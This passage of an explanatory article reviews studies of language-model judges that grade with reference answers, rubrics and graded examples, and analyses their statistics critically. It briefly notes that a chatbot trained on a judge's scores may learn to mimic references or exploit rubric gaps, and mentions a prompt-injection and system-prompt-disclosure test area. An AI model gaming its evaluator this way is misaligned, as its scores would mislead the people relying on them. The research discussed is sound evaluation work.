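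*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reports kappas for judges given criteria and for judges given reference answers, but these figures don't show which aid works better, because the paper compares the criteria-based verdicts with people's preferences between two responses and the reference-based verdicts with judgments of correctness.

### Weaker responses that resemble the aid

Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the weaker response in each pair to resemble the reference or appear to satisfy the rubric. They instructed it not to change the response's actual quality. The table averages the results over the six judges.

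| Weaker responses | No aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reference as aid | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Rewritten to resemble the reference | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Original, rubric as aid | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Rewritten to suit the rubric | 67.9% | 66.9% |

Both aids stopped helping once the weaker responses resembled the reference. All six models were then slightly less accurate with the reference than without it, and the same was true of the rubric. DeepSeek-R1 lost 4.5 points with the reference, but no other model lost more than 1.7.

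Much of the fall in accuracy happened without the aids, although Li and colleagues attribute it to biases that the aids induce. When the weaker responses were rewritten to resemble the reference, accuracy fell by 12.8 points among judges who saw the reference and by 8.3 points among judges who didn't. The rewriting alone therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the fall. The rewritten responses may have looked more polished to any judge. Some may even have become better, in which case the original labels were no longer right.

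The benchmark also exaggerates how often this would happen in ordinary grading. The researchers first tried the rewriting on a sample from every area, then took most of their pairs from the areas where it had affected accuracy most. Students usually haven't seen the reference answer, so they can't imitate it. A chatbot trained on a judge's scores may still learn to write such answers, because training rewards whatever the judge scores highly.

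Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are more susceptible to these biases. DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of 3.4 points over the two kinds of rewriting, compared with 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, lost only 0.6, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model they tested.

### Copying the form or the method of a reference

A smaller part of ComplexEval used human-written references and rubrics, including official solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The judges had to find the error in a flawed solution. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote the solution but left the error in place, which makes these cases easier to interpret than the rewritten pairs.

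Format bias means that a judge favours work that looks like the reference. When a flawed solution was given the layout and phrasing of the official one, GPT-4o-mini failed in 55% of cases to locate an error it had located before, compared with 8% when the solution was unchanged. Li and colleagues suspect that judges take stock expressions such as "therefore" and "let x be" as signs of quality.

Judges can also give too much weight to whether a solution uses the same method as the reference. For example, an official solution might prove a result by contradiction, while a student proves it directly and makes a mistake. If the student's solution is rewritten as a proof by contradiction with the same mistake, the judge may accept it. After rewrites like this, QwQ-32B stopped identifying the error in 47% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 36%, compared with 11% and 8% for unchanged solutions.

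These figures compare altered solutions with unaltered ones, and don't separate the effect of seeing the reference from the effect of neater presentation. They also cover only bad work that resembles the reference. An expert may worry more about the opposite error, in which the judge rejects a valid proof because it takes a different approach from the reference. Li and colleagues include that error in their definition of fixation, but this test didn't measure it.

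The results for creative writing are harder to interpret because a story that takes ideas from a better one may deserve a higher score. Four of the five judges raised a story's score by at least half a point in 44% to 53% of cases after it had borrowed from a reference story, compared with 7% to 19% when the story was unchanged.

### What a rubric leaves out

An expert might write a rubric for history essays with criteria for structure, evidence and vocabulary, but forget to require an answer to the question. A judge who works through the three criteria may then give high marks to an essay about the wrong war, even though a judge with no rubric would probably notice the error. Li and colleagues call this a loophole bias, and it is a practical consequence of Sadler's objection that any list of criteria is only a sample of what matters.

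In creative writing, changes that exploited gaps in the rubric raised scores by at least half a point in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the judge, which was 8 to 12 percentage points more often than for unchanged stories. Li and colleagues describe the bias as negligible in role-play, where judges deducted points for specified faults. That is true of the three ordinary models, but the rate roughly doubled for the two reasoning models, from 15% to 30% for QwQ-32B and from 13% to 25% for DeepSeek-R1. Precise deductions therefore may not close the gaps for every judge.

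A judge's impression of one criterion can also influence the scores on others, a halo effect that gives an essay with excellent evidence a good mark for its muddled structure too. This defeats much of the purpose of a rubric, because an expert learns little more from four scores that always rise and fall together than from one. The effect was stronger in creative writing than in role-play, where the judges assessed each dimension independently.

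Using a separate prompt for each criterion reduces the problem, but it costs more and can produce false positives. Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 distinct faults. Judges who assessed all the criteria together never found more than about 15. Judges who assessed one criterion at a time had no such limit, but they reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. If an expert deducts a mark per fault, those faultless dialogues would lose one or two marks.

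Even the numbers beside a rubric's descriptions can affect a judge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed rubric scales so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, left the descriptions unchanged, and then converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge who follows the descriptions should give the same verdict either way.

On a set of summaries, Google's Gemma 4 gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the test with the normal scale, but 80.8% when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4's agreement fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement by more than two points in 30 of 35 combinations. German and Austrian teachers, for whom 1 is the best grade, may therefore get slightly different results if they give a model their usual scale. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions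 and averaging.

### Rewriting a reference as a rubric

An expert who already has reference answers could turn each one into a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models do this for thousands of medical and scientific questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. In the reference answer, the calculated dose for a full correction is 780 units, but the recommended dose is about 150 because correcting too fast is risky.

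A judge with only this reference might be impressed by a response that recommends 780, since the number and the formula both match. The rubric prevents that by giving the recommendation of about 150 as much weight as the formula and including another criterion for explaining why the first dose is only partial. In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call criteria like these "atomic" because a judge decides only whether a response meets each one, not how well. The ComplexEval rubrics, which assigned percentages to clarity and completeness, left far more to the judge.

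Gunjal and colleagues compared reference answers with rubrics by using each to train a small Qwen model. The model answered medical questions, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers using the aid being tested, and training made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored high. If one aid leads to better scoring, the model trained with it should give better answers. The researchers measured answer quality on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers with criteria written by physicians.

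| What the judge saw during training | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| No aid | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics derived from reference answers led to a model that scored 4.2 points higher than the reference answers themselves did. They also did about as well as rubrics that people wrote. This is encouraging for experts who find it easier to answer a question than to list criteria.

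The test favoured the rubrics, however, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics. A model that has learned to satisfy one checklist of medical points is likely to do well on another. Gunjal and colleagues describe the rubrics' advantage over reference answers as small but consistent in their main experiments, which included a multiple-choice science test without this problem.

The rubrics also contained more than the references. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them, and it reasons better than the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge therefore benefited from o3-mini's medical knowledge. Even without seeing the references, o3-mini wrote rubrics that worked as well as the references (32.0% against 31.7%). Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubrics significantly outperformed references, but a gap of 0.3 points can't support that. Isolating the effect of the rubric format would require the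 judge to turn each reference into a rubric itself.

A model can also add requirements that nobody asked for. The reference answer to one chemistry question is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Its rubric has seven criteria, one of which requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word that also appears in the question and is apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". An expert could catch such mistakes by reading the rubrics, which should take much less time than writing them.

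### Questions with many good answers

A reference is probably most useful when only one answer is right. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on 500 pairs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and bad answers, was 0.645 with no aid, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. According to the paper, this task was partly mechanical because a correct answer repeated the reference.

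On 310 summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, a reference summary instead led the judge to report errors in correct sentences. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. The evidence of harm is much weaker than the evidence of benefit. The increase in these false reports was statistically significant under one way of scoring the judge's reports (p = 0.047) but not under the other (p = 0.133).

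Leaving out the reference can also make judges too generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 judges gave scores clustered near the top of the scale when they rated single responses without a reference. Most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with. Not all judges are generous, since the models that graded English learners' essays from written criteria were too severe, but a reference may still help a judge notice what a fluent response has missed.

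Legal essays combine both situations, since a case may involve settled points of law that can be argued in many ways. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives three model judges the case, a reference solution and the essay, then takes the median of their scores. It doesn't compare this method with grading by rubric or grading without a reference.

For each case, the judges also score three control answers. One is the reference solution, which should get close to full marks. Another only repeats the facts of the case and should get very few. The third, and the most useful for detecting format bias, is the reference solution to a different case. It has the structure and vocabulary of excellent legal writing but answers the wrong question, so a judge who gives it a high score is rewarding those features. Anyone with reference answers to two questions can run this check by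 swapping them.

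## Examples placed inside a rubric

An expert who has both a rubric and some graded work can combine them, as Sadler proposed in the 1980s. Some developers of automatic graders write a short illustration into a criterion, while others leave the criteria unchanged and show the judge a whole response that an expert has graded. Here is one criterion for the puddle question in each form.

| Form | What the judge receives |
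|---|---|
| Criterion alone | "Explains that liquid water turns into vapour" |
| With an illustration | "Explains that liquid water turns into vapour (e.g. 'it evaporates')" |
| With a graded response | The criterion, then a student's answer, "The sun heats it and the water goes up into the air", with the verdict "not met" and the reason "Never mentions a change to vapour" |

The illustration adds only a few words, but it shows only a successful answer. A judge who takes it too literally might reject "it becomes a gas" for not matching it. Behaviourally anchored rating scales, which put a sample of behaviour beside each point on the scale, carry a similar risk. The graded response shows an answer that falls just short, which is often harder to describe than a successful one. However, it takes longer to read, and most of it may be irrelevant to the criterion.

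### Short illustrations in research rubrics

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of examples inside rubrics for judging reports by deep research agents, AI systems that search the web and write long answers. The benchmark has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per request. The criteria's writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but were not necessarily specialists.

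Three agents answered every request, producing 303 reports. Nine annotators supplied the human verdicts. A model then judged whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion. For a two-way scale, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible verdicts. The table shows it out of 100.

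| Scale and agent | Without examples | With examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, Perplexity | 69.6 | 72.4 | 50.8 |
| Two-way, Gemini | 73.3 | 76.0 | 56.4 |
| Two-way, OpenAI | 70.9 | 72.1 | 52.8 |
| Three-way, Perplexity | 52.3 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Three-way, Gemini | 53.9 | 56.7 | 41.7 |
| Three-way, OpenAI | 53.2 | 55.7 | 38.7 |

Sharma and colleagues describe the gain from examples as 3% to 4% on the two-way scale and 2% to 3% on the three-way scale, but their results show gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points on the two-way scale and 2.5 to 3.6 points on the three-way scale. Either way, examples helped a little for all three agents. The two-way verdicts are the three-way verdicts with two categories merged, so the table contains three comparisons rather than six independent ones. The paper gives no margins of error for them.

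The researchers seem to have removed examples from the original criteria, although they describe adding them. The results with examples are identical to those for the original criteria, and the appendix contains the instructions they gave a language model for deleting examples from a criterion. The judge without examples therefore worked from a cut version of the experts' criteria. The annotators probably graded from the full version, in which case they had information that this judge lacked.

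The deletions probably also removed facts and definitions along with illustrations. One sample in the instructions is a list of acceptable sources, including the National Library of Medicine and publications from well-known universities. Another begins with "i.e.", which normally introduces a definition. A judge who loses the list no longer knows which sources the expert had in mind, much like a judge who loses a reference answer. Some of the small gain may therefore come from facts and definitions rather than from seeing what good work looks like.

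To keep the judge from reading the examples too literally, Sharma and colleagues told it that the lists of correct answers were not exhaustive and that it should decide for itself what else qualified. They did not test the judge without this note, but an expert could add it to a rubric with almost no effort.

### When a model expands the criteria

Having a language model rewrite each criterion in more detail lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points (last column), slightly more than the 15% to 20% that Sharma and colleagues report. Random guessing would score about 50 on the two-way scale, so the judge did hardly better than chance on Perplexity's reports.

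Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the meaning of the criteria and put the emphasis in the wrong places. They conclude that clarity comes from precision rather than elaboration, and that automatic expansion can't replace an expert.

But the expansions added examples as well. The researchers told the model to expand each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, with specific examples, definitions, boundary conditions and any missing information. The experiment therefore compares an expert's short criterion, which often includes the expert's examples, with a much longer one that includes a model's examples. It doesn't compare examples with elaboration, and it can't show which of the additions caused the harm.

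A rewrite of the puddle criterion might say that the answer "explains that liquid water turns into vapour, identifying evaporation as a change of state that occurs below boiling point as energetic molecules escape from the surface (e.g. ...)". The answer "the heat turns the water into vapour" meets the original criterion but fails this one. A judge who applies the new version faithfully will disagree about that answer with a human who graded by the old one.

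This probably explains much of the drop, since the human verdicts stayed the same while the criteria changed. The researchers didn't have people grade reports with the longer criteria, so we don't know whether those criteria were also harder to apply. Models can write usable criteria in other circumstances, as Gunjal and colleagues found with medical questions, but the drop is a good reason not to have a model revise a finished rubric without checking the new verdicts against the expert's.

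### One expert-graded answer for every task

*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used whole graded responses instead. The benchmark, from ByteDance, contains 1,346 professional tasks in areas such as finance, law and education. In one, a credit analyst has to compare the order books, profit margins and cash flow of two American defence companies. Most tasks have 15 to 40 pass-or-fail criteria, called checkpoints, which experts weighted from 1 to 10.

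The researchers call their grading method ShotJudge. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5 answers the task.
2. Experts who don't know which model wrote the answer mark every checkpoint as met or not met and explain why.
3. A second group of senior experts checks those verdicts and reasons.
4. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task, the rubric and the graded GPT-5 answer. It then marks the same checkpoints for another model's answer.

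The final score is the weight of the checkpoints that the answer meets, divided by the total weight.

A graded answer to the same task shows the judge how strict the experts are and which mistakes to look for. For example, if the experts note that GPT-5 took one company's sales from the wrong year, the judge can look for the same mistake in the next answer. If the note also gives the correct figure, the judge can check the next answer against it, so the graded answer partly serves as a reference answer.

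A single graded answer is less informative about any one checkpoint, because the judge sees it either met or missed, but never both. If GPT-5's answer easily met the checkpoint on cash flow, the judge learns that this much is enough, but not how much less would have been too little. Adding a second answer, chosen because it failed where the first succeeded, would fill many of these gaps but take more expert time.

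ShotJudge's agreement with experts was 52.0%, measured as the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. This measure mainly penalises cases where the judge and the expert prefer different responses. If every comparison counted as agreement or disagreement, the judge agreed with the experts 76% of the time and disagreed 24% of the time. If some were ties that counted as neither, it agreed at least 52% but less than 76% of the time. Because the measure depends on which response scores higher, it gives little information about whether the judge's scores are too high or too low.

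*Xpertbench* reports that ShotJudge did significantly better than standard judges without examples, but its main text doesn't give those judges' scores or specify whether they had the same rubric. The 52.0% therefore can't show how much the graded answer added to the checkpoints. A benefit is plausible, because removing graded samples clearly hurt the essay scorer that Huynh and colleagues built, but the published figures don't establish one.

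The researchers also hoped that the experts' verdicts would stop the judge from favouring responses like its own. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own answers lowest of the 14 models, at 38.2%, so any favouritism didn't help it much. But without results from the same judge working without a graded answer, we can't tell whether the example reduced favouritism.

Each new task needs a new expert-graded answer, so the method takes a lot of expert time. The researchers prepared graded answers for only 245 of the 1,346 tasks. At the benchmark's average of 17 checkpoints per task, that is about 4,200 verdicts with reasons, which the senior experts then have to check. The work is worthwhile if many responses to each task need grading, as with a benchmark that tests every new model or an exam question with thousands of answers, but it makes little sense for an expert who expects to see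 each question only once.

### Balanced examples for each criterion

The software in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sends the judge one criterion at a time, with examples chosen for that criterion alone. It draws the examples from graded work kept separate from the test data, and balances positive and negative verdicts as far as possible.

Balancing passing and failing examples matters most when nearly every student meets a criterion. In a collection of answers to university chemistry questions, 93% of students met a criterion about whole-number ratios. Five random examples for that criterion would include no failures about 70% of the time. Balanced examples ensure that the judge sees failures, but they also make failure look far more common than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch balance the verdicts so that the judge won't infer from the examples how often students pass.

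They tested the method on that chemistry collection of 1,240 answers and 27 criteria. The test set had 819 verdicts on about 120 student answers. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of the verdicts with no examples and on 80.7% with five examples per criterion. Adding the examples corrected 54 wrong verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

If all 819 verdicts were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But each student's answer received six to eight verdicts, and an oddly written answer could change several of them together. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore don't claim that the gain is statistically significant. A separate set of runs makes the gain more believable. Agreement was 77.2% with no examples, 79.0% with three, 80.0% with five, 79.7% with ten and 80.8% with twenty, so most of the benefit came from the first five.

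The prompted model still missed much of the graders' standard after seeing twenty examples. In earlier research, RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, matched 86.8% of verdicts after training on 80% of the graded answers. An expert with hundreds of graded answers may therefore do better to train a model on them than to pick a few for a prompt, although training takes more work.

Examples helped least with a kind of criterion that needed another sentence of explanation. For two of the chemistry questions, the rubric has one criterion for fully explaining a relationship and another for partially explaining it. In a further run with five examples, the judge matched the graders on the partial criterion for only 5 of 32 answers to one question and 14 of 31 to the other. These were the two worst results among the 27 criteria, and they accounted for 44 of the run's 156 errors.

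The judge gave credit for partial explanations where the human graders had not, probably because the graders treated the two criteria as alternatives, so a student who earned the marks for a full explanation did not also receive the mark for a partial one. A judge that sees only the partial criterion can easily decide that a full explanation also meets it. If that is what happened, the expert could fix it by writing "Award this only if the explanation is incomplete". Otherwise, the judge would have to infer this rule from a few full explanations marked "not met", which look like mistakes.

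The same software gave mixed results on chatbot conversations, where the default settings included three examples. Accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher with the examples for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points higher for GPT-5.4 nano, but 2.1 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from a single run of 480 verdicts, so the differences amount to 3 to 13 verdicts. A language model wrote the correct labels, so this test couldn't measure how well the examples conveyed an expert's standard.

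### Small models that judge compliance

The largest reported gains come from the smallest experiment, in Dussert's *Who judges the judges?* (2026). Four small models checked whether chatbot responses complied with principles from European law and security guidance, using four true-or-false questions for each of five areas, including privacy and human oversight. Dussert then added five labelled examples per area to the prompt and measured how much the models' agreement with the correct answers changed on 44 cases.

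| Judge | Change with examples, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | +11.8 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | +8.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +5.1 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | −0.2 |

Each model answered four questions about each of the 44 cases, giving 176 answers per model, so Gemma's gain amounts to about 21 answers and Mistral's to about nine. Answers about the same response tend to be right or wrong together, so the 176 answers contain less information than 176 independent ones would. An agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 7 points if all the answers were independent, and about 14 points if the four answers for each case were always all right or all wrong. Testing the same cases twice makes the change somewhat more certain than this, but not enough to rank the four models by how much they gained.

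The results for single areas are even less reliable. Qwen's agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection, where a user tries to slip in instructions that override the chatbot's own, and fell by 30 points on human oversight. Each area had at most ten cases, and Dussert estimates that agreement for one area is uncertain by about 30 points in either direction. These two changes may therefore be real effects that offset each other in Qwen's overall change of −0.2 points, or they may be mostly chance.

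Three of the four models improved, but if examples were as likely to lower agreement as to raise it, at least three of four would improve 31% of the time by chance. Changing the order of the four questions also moved the scores a lot. One order lowered Phi-4-mini's agreement by 11.2 points compared with the original order, which is more than the examples raised it. Dussert tested the examples with only the original order.

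The five examples for each of five areas total 25. Taking them out of the collection of 49 cases would have left 24 for the test, but Dussert tested 44, so the examples may have come from elsewhere or changed from case to case. If some test cases also appeared as examples, part of the gain would come from copying answers. Dussert also wrote the questions and labelled the cases alone, so the experiment measures agreement with one researcher's reading of the rules, which no panel of legal or security experts has checked.

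Even a real gain might not mean that the models understood the rules better. In Dussert's scheme, "true" always means that the response complies. If a response reveals nothing, the right answer to "Does the response reveal parts of the system prompt?" is therefore "true", although an ordinary reader would answer "no". Eleven of the 20 questions work this way, including three of the four on prompt injection, where Qwen agreed with the labels only 41.7% of the time without examples.

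A few labelled cases would make this convention obvious, just as demonstrations may have shown PaLM 2 which reply to name when the question was about harm. Learning the convention can't explain the whole gain, because three of the four privacy questions are also reversed and Qwen answered those correctly 65% of the time without help. Rewording the questions so that "true" means "yes" would show how much of the gain remains.

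## Criteria derived from expert-scored examples

Dussert's labelled cases may have helped the small models mainly by showing them a convention that could have been stated in one sentence. A language model could write such sentences by reading the scored examples and finding criteria that explain the scores. The judge would then receive the criteria instead of the examples. The expert would only have to score work, which Sadler thought teachers find easier than describing what they want.

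Suppose a model reads the three invented essays whose scores rose with both length and quality of argument. It might write "Strong essays answer the obvious objection" or "Strong essays develop their points over at least 800 words". The expert can read the second criterion and delete it. A judge who reads the essays directly could also conclude that length matters, but nobody would know until the scores went wrong.

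### Drafting, testing and revising

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, built an early version of this idea called AutoCalibrate, with GPT-4 as both the writer of the criteria and the judge. For news summaries, it worked like this:

1. Experts score a set of summaries for one quality, such as fluency.
2. GPT-4 reads a random sample of 4 to 12 summaries with their scores and writes criteria that would explain them. Different samples and repeated attempts produce about 60 drafts.
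3. GPT-4 scores the whole set with each draft, and the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts' go forward.
4. GPT-4 reads a few summaries that it badly misjudged with a draft, and revises the draft.
5. The judge receives the version with the highest correlation.

The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human scores, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

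| Task | GPT-4 without criteria | With derived criteria |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, NewsRoom collection | 0.578 | 0.638 |
| News summaries, SummEval collection | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| Sentences written from structured data | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.643 | 0.703 |

The criteria helped on every task, and revision accounted for about 35% of the gain where Liu and colleagues measured it separately. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the correlations are mainly of historical interest. They may also be too high, because the method picks the draft that correlates best with the expert scores, out of many, and the paper describes no separate set of scores for the final test. The judge in the first column had only the name of the quality and the scale, so the experiment shows that derived criteria were better than none, but not that they were better than putting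 the same examples in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues found that 8 to 12 examples were enough to write effective criteria on all the tasks. That is the number GPT-4 saw while writing one draft, but choosing among the drafts took the whole scored set. An expert with only a dozen scored summaries could get a draft but would have few left to test it with.

Many drafts described each score separately. In one, a summary that scores 4 is "mostly relevant" and one that scores 3 is "somewhat relevant". Sadler thought such wording conveyed little without examples. Drafts that described each score worked about as well as drafts that described good summaries in general. But the test compared only rankings, so it could not show whether either kind conveyed to GPT-4 how good a summary must be to earn a 4.

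Criteria that people can read are easier to check. After GPT-4 was given some misjudged summaries, it added to the fluency criteria that a summary should have the right format and not be a list of bullet points. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.64. The experts may have disliked bullet points, or the few summaries GPT-4 was given may have had bullet points and also been badly written. The experts could have read the new criterion and quickly said whether it matched their standards.

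### Criteria from pairs that are hard to separate

A model asked what makes a good response tends to list general qualities such as clarity and completeness. Two decent responses usually have both, so the list doesn't help a judge choose between them. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives criteria from the pairs that a judge gets wrong or barely gets right. The name comes from a classification method in which the cases nearest the boundary between two classes determine where it lies.

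Their system starts from about 36,600 pairs of responses in HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences. A model sees which response people preferred and proposes two to six criteria that it meets more fully than the other. The system collects these criteria in a bank and learns how important each one is and which requests it is relevant to. It can then calculate a margin for every pair:

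margin = sum over the criteria of (relevance × importance × verdict)

The verdict is +1 if only the preferred response meets the criterion, −1 if only the other does, and 0 if both or neither do. The system then adds 0.25 if the judge rates the preferred response as better on that criterion and subtracts 0.25 if not.

Suppose two emails both meet the criteria "includes only what the user asked for" and "has a friendly tone". Each criterion's weight is its relevance times its importance, which is 0.4 for content and 0.2 for tone. The preferred email is better on content and the other is friendlier, so the margin is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The system treats any pair with a margin of 0.2 or less as a support pair, meaning one that needs better criteria. If the other email had failed the content criterion, the margin would have been 0.45 and the pair would not have been a support pair.

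For each support pair, a model also writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The system derives more criteria from these comparisons, adjusts the weights and removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. After three rounds, the bank holds 1,024 criteria. For each new request, the system chooses six criteria before the judge sees any responses.

Sun and colleagues tested the criteria on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because their superficial features tend to mislead judges. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model.

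| Criteria given to the judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge from the request alone | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% |
| Written by people for each request | 83.1% |

The judge got just three fewer pairs right with the derived criteria than with the human criteria. It was right on 152 pairs only with the derived criteria and on 155 only with the human criteria, so an expert might gain a good deal from combining them.

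Accuracy fell by 5.2 points when Sun and colleagues used every pair for the later rounds instead of only the support pairs. It fell by 9.3 points when they asked the model what makes a good response rather than what separates the two responses in a pair.

But the largest loss, 18.5 points, came from giving the six chosen criteria equal weight. The highest-ranked criterion alone gave 81.5% accuracy, so the other five may have outweighed it. Much of what the system learned from the pairs is therefore in the weights it gives the criteria, which depend on the request and are much harder for an expert to check than a written sentence.

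The bank has 159 criteria about code, but they account for only 32 of the 45,693 selections that the paper reports. The system chose the bank's 33 safety criteria 14,603 times. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a few criteria about clear refusals, which fit many requests. Yet accuracy on code was 83.4% with the selected criteria, compared with 59.0% when the judge wrote its own. It isn't obvious why general criteria and criteria about refusals would help so much with code, so the result needs an independent replication.

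### Accidents and omissions

Some criteria in the bank apply only to the example they came from. One of those with the highest weights requires the response to give the probability of hitting exactly two shots as 6p²(1 − p)², which is the answer to a homework question. This criterion probably did little harm, because the system chose science and maths criteria only twice.

Of the 159 code criteria, 118 concern format, such as whether the code appears in a properly marked block. Sun and colleagues explain that preferences about code in HelpSteer3 often depended on presentation, so the system learned a real pattern in its examples. But a judge who applies these criteria can prefer neat code that doesn't work to working code that looks worse.

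The bank also lacks an obvious criterion, which is whether the response did the task. When one user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, the judge using the derived criteria preferred a tidy list of suggestions to the revised text the user wanted. With the human criteria, which required a revised self-introduction, the judge chose correctly. The derived criteria probably miss this because both responses in most training pairs at least attempt the task, so comparing them doesn't show that it matters. An expert who read the bank could add this criterion in one sentence.

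Judges can be less accurate with derived criteria than with none. On the safety questions in RewardBench, accuracy fell from 91.4% without criteria to 82.8% with the bank, and on those in RewardBench 2 it fell from 83.3% to 72.4%. Only 3% of the bank concerns safety, because HelpSteer3 contains few pairs about refusals. Across these and other general benchmarks, average accuracy hardly changed (87.0% without criteria and 87.2% with them), so the large gain on RubricBench is not typical.

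### Examples for the model that writes the criteria

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested whether seeing examples changes the criteria that models write. Using their framework, GER-Eval, they had five models write criteria for four kinds of text. In one condition a model saw only a task description, and in another it also saw texts that people had rated high and low.

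On average, 78% of the models' criteria matched a human criterion when the models were given no examples, and 77% did when they were given good and bad examples. The share rose from 73% to 94% for Llama and fell from 86% to 68% for GPT-4o, but each figure is based on only about 20 criteria. Matching is also a poor test of whether the examples helped, because if a model correctly inferred the raters' unwritten preference from their scores, the new criterion would count as a mismatch.

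In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) gave a model existing rubrics instead of scored answers. The model read physicians' rubrics for 20 questions, then wrote a rubric for a different medical question. A judge then scored physicians' answers to 300 questions, once with the model's rubrics and once with the physicians' own.

The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 when the model was given no other rubrics, 0.47 with 20 random ones and 0.50 with rubrics for similar questions. Dhole and Agichtein got their best result, 0.55, by using rubrics for similar questions and turning off the model's reasoning. They apparently didn't test random rubrics with reasoning off, so the fair comparison is between 0.47 and 0.50, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

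Whether the model saw any example rubrics had a much clearer effect on how high the scores were. The answers averaged 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics, −0.04 with rubrics the model wrote without examples, and 0.40 with those it wrote after seeing random examples. A rubric that Dhole and Agichtein print suggests why. It covers the case of a woman in labour at a small rural health post and gives negative points for good conduct, such as −2 for "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". A response that met all ten criteria would score zero, because the positive and negative points each total 17.

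The physicians' rubrics use negative points for bad conduct, and a few examples probably made that clear to the model. The examples didn't completely prevent sign errors, since the rubric based on similar questions still takes off 10 points for avoiding unsafe treatments. Anyone who checks the rubric can fix this by making the points positive.

Judges may interpret even a sensible criterion differently. Siro and colleagues had several models apply criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 for conversations but from −0.02 to 0.19 for summaries of biomedical papers. Sun and colleagues' bank, by contrast, worked nearly as well with four other judges, which chose correctly on 77% to 82% of RubricBench pairs. An expert in a specialised field should probably retest derived criteria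 before switching to another model.

### Keeping the examples as well

If criteria leave out something the examples contained, the judge could receive both. Siro and colleagues compared human-written criteria with and without demonstrations. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human scores for the same five models.

| Text | Criteria only | Criteria and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
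| Chatbot responses | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| News summaries | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Conversations | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Demonstrations helped a little where the criteria alone had left room for improvement. They did not fix the poor results on the biomedical summaries, probably because the models lacked the knowledge to check the content.

Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a system that keeps derived rules and past examples in separate stores. An expert comments on a judge's verdict, perhaps that a reply to a customer is accurate but too cold. A model turns the comment into a general guideline, and the system also saves the example. For each new item, the judge receives all the guidelines and the five most similar examples. An expert whose standard changes can delete or overwrite the old records. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, by Hassell,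 Zhang and colleagues, studies a related approach in which a model writes the critiques from labelled examples.

Databricks, which built MemAlign, tested it by removing the guidelines and the examples one at a time, and agreement fell in both cases. The test covered only one criterion, whether a response interpreted technical terms correctly, and one small model, GPT-4.1 mini. In a related test, the judge learned slightly more from written comments than from scores alone with five or fewer examples, and the difference shrank as examples were added.

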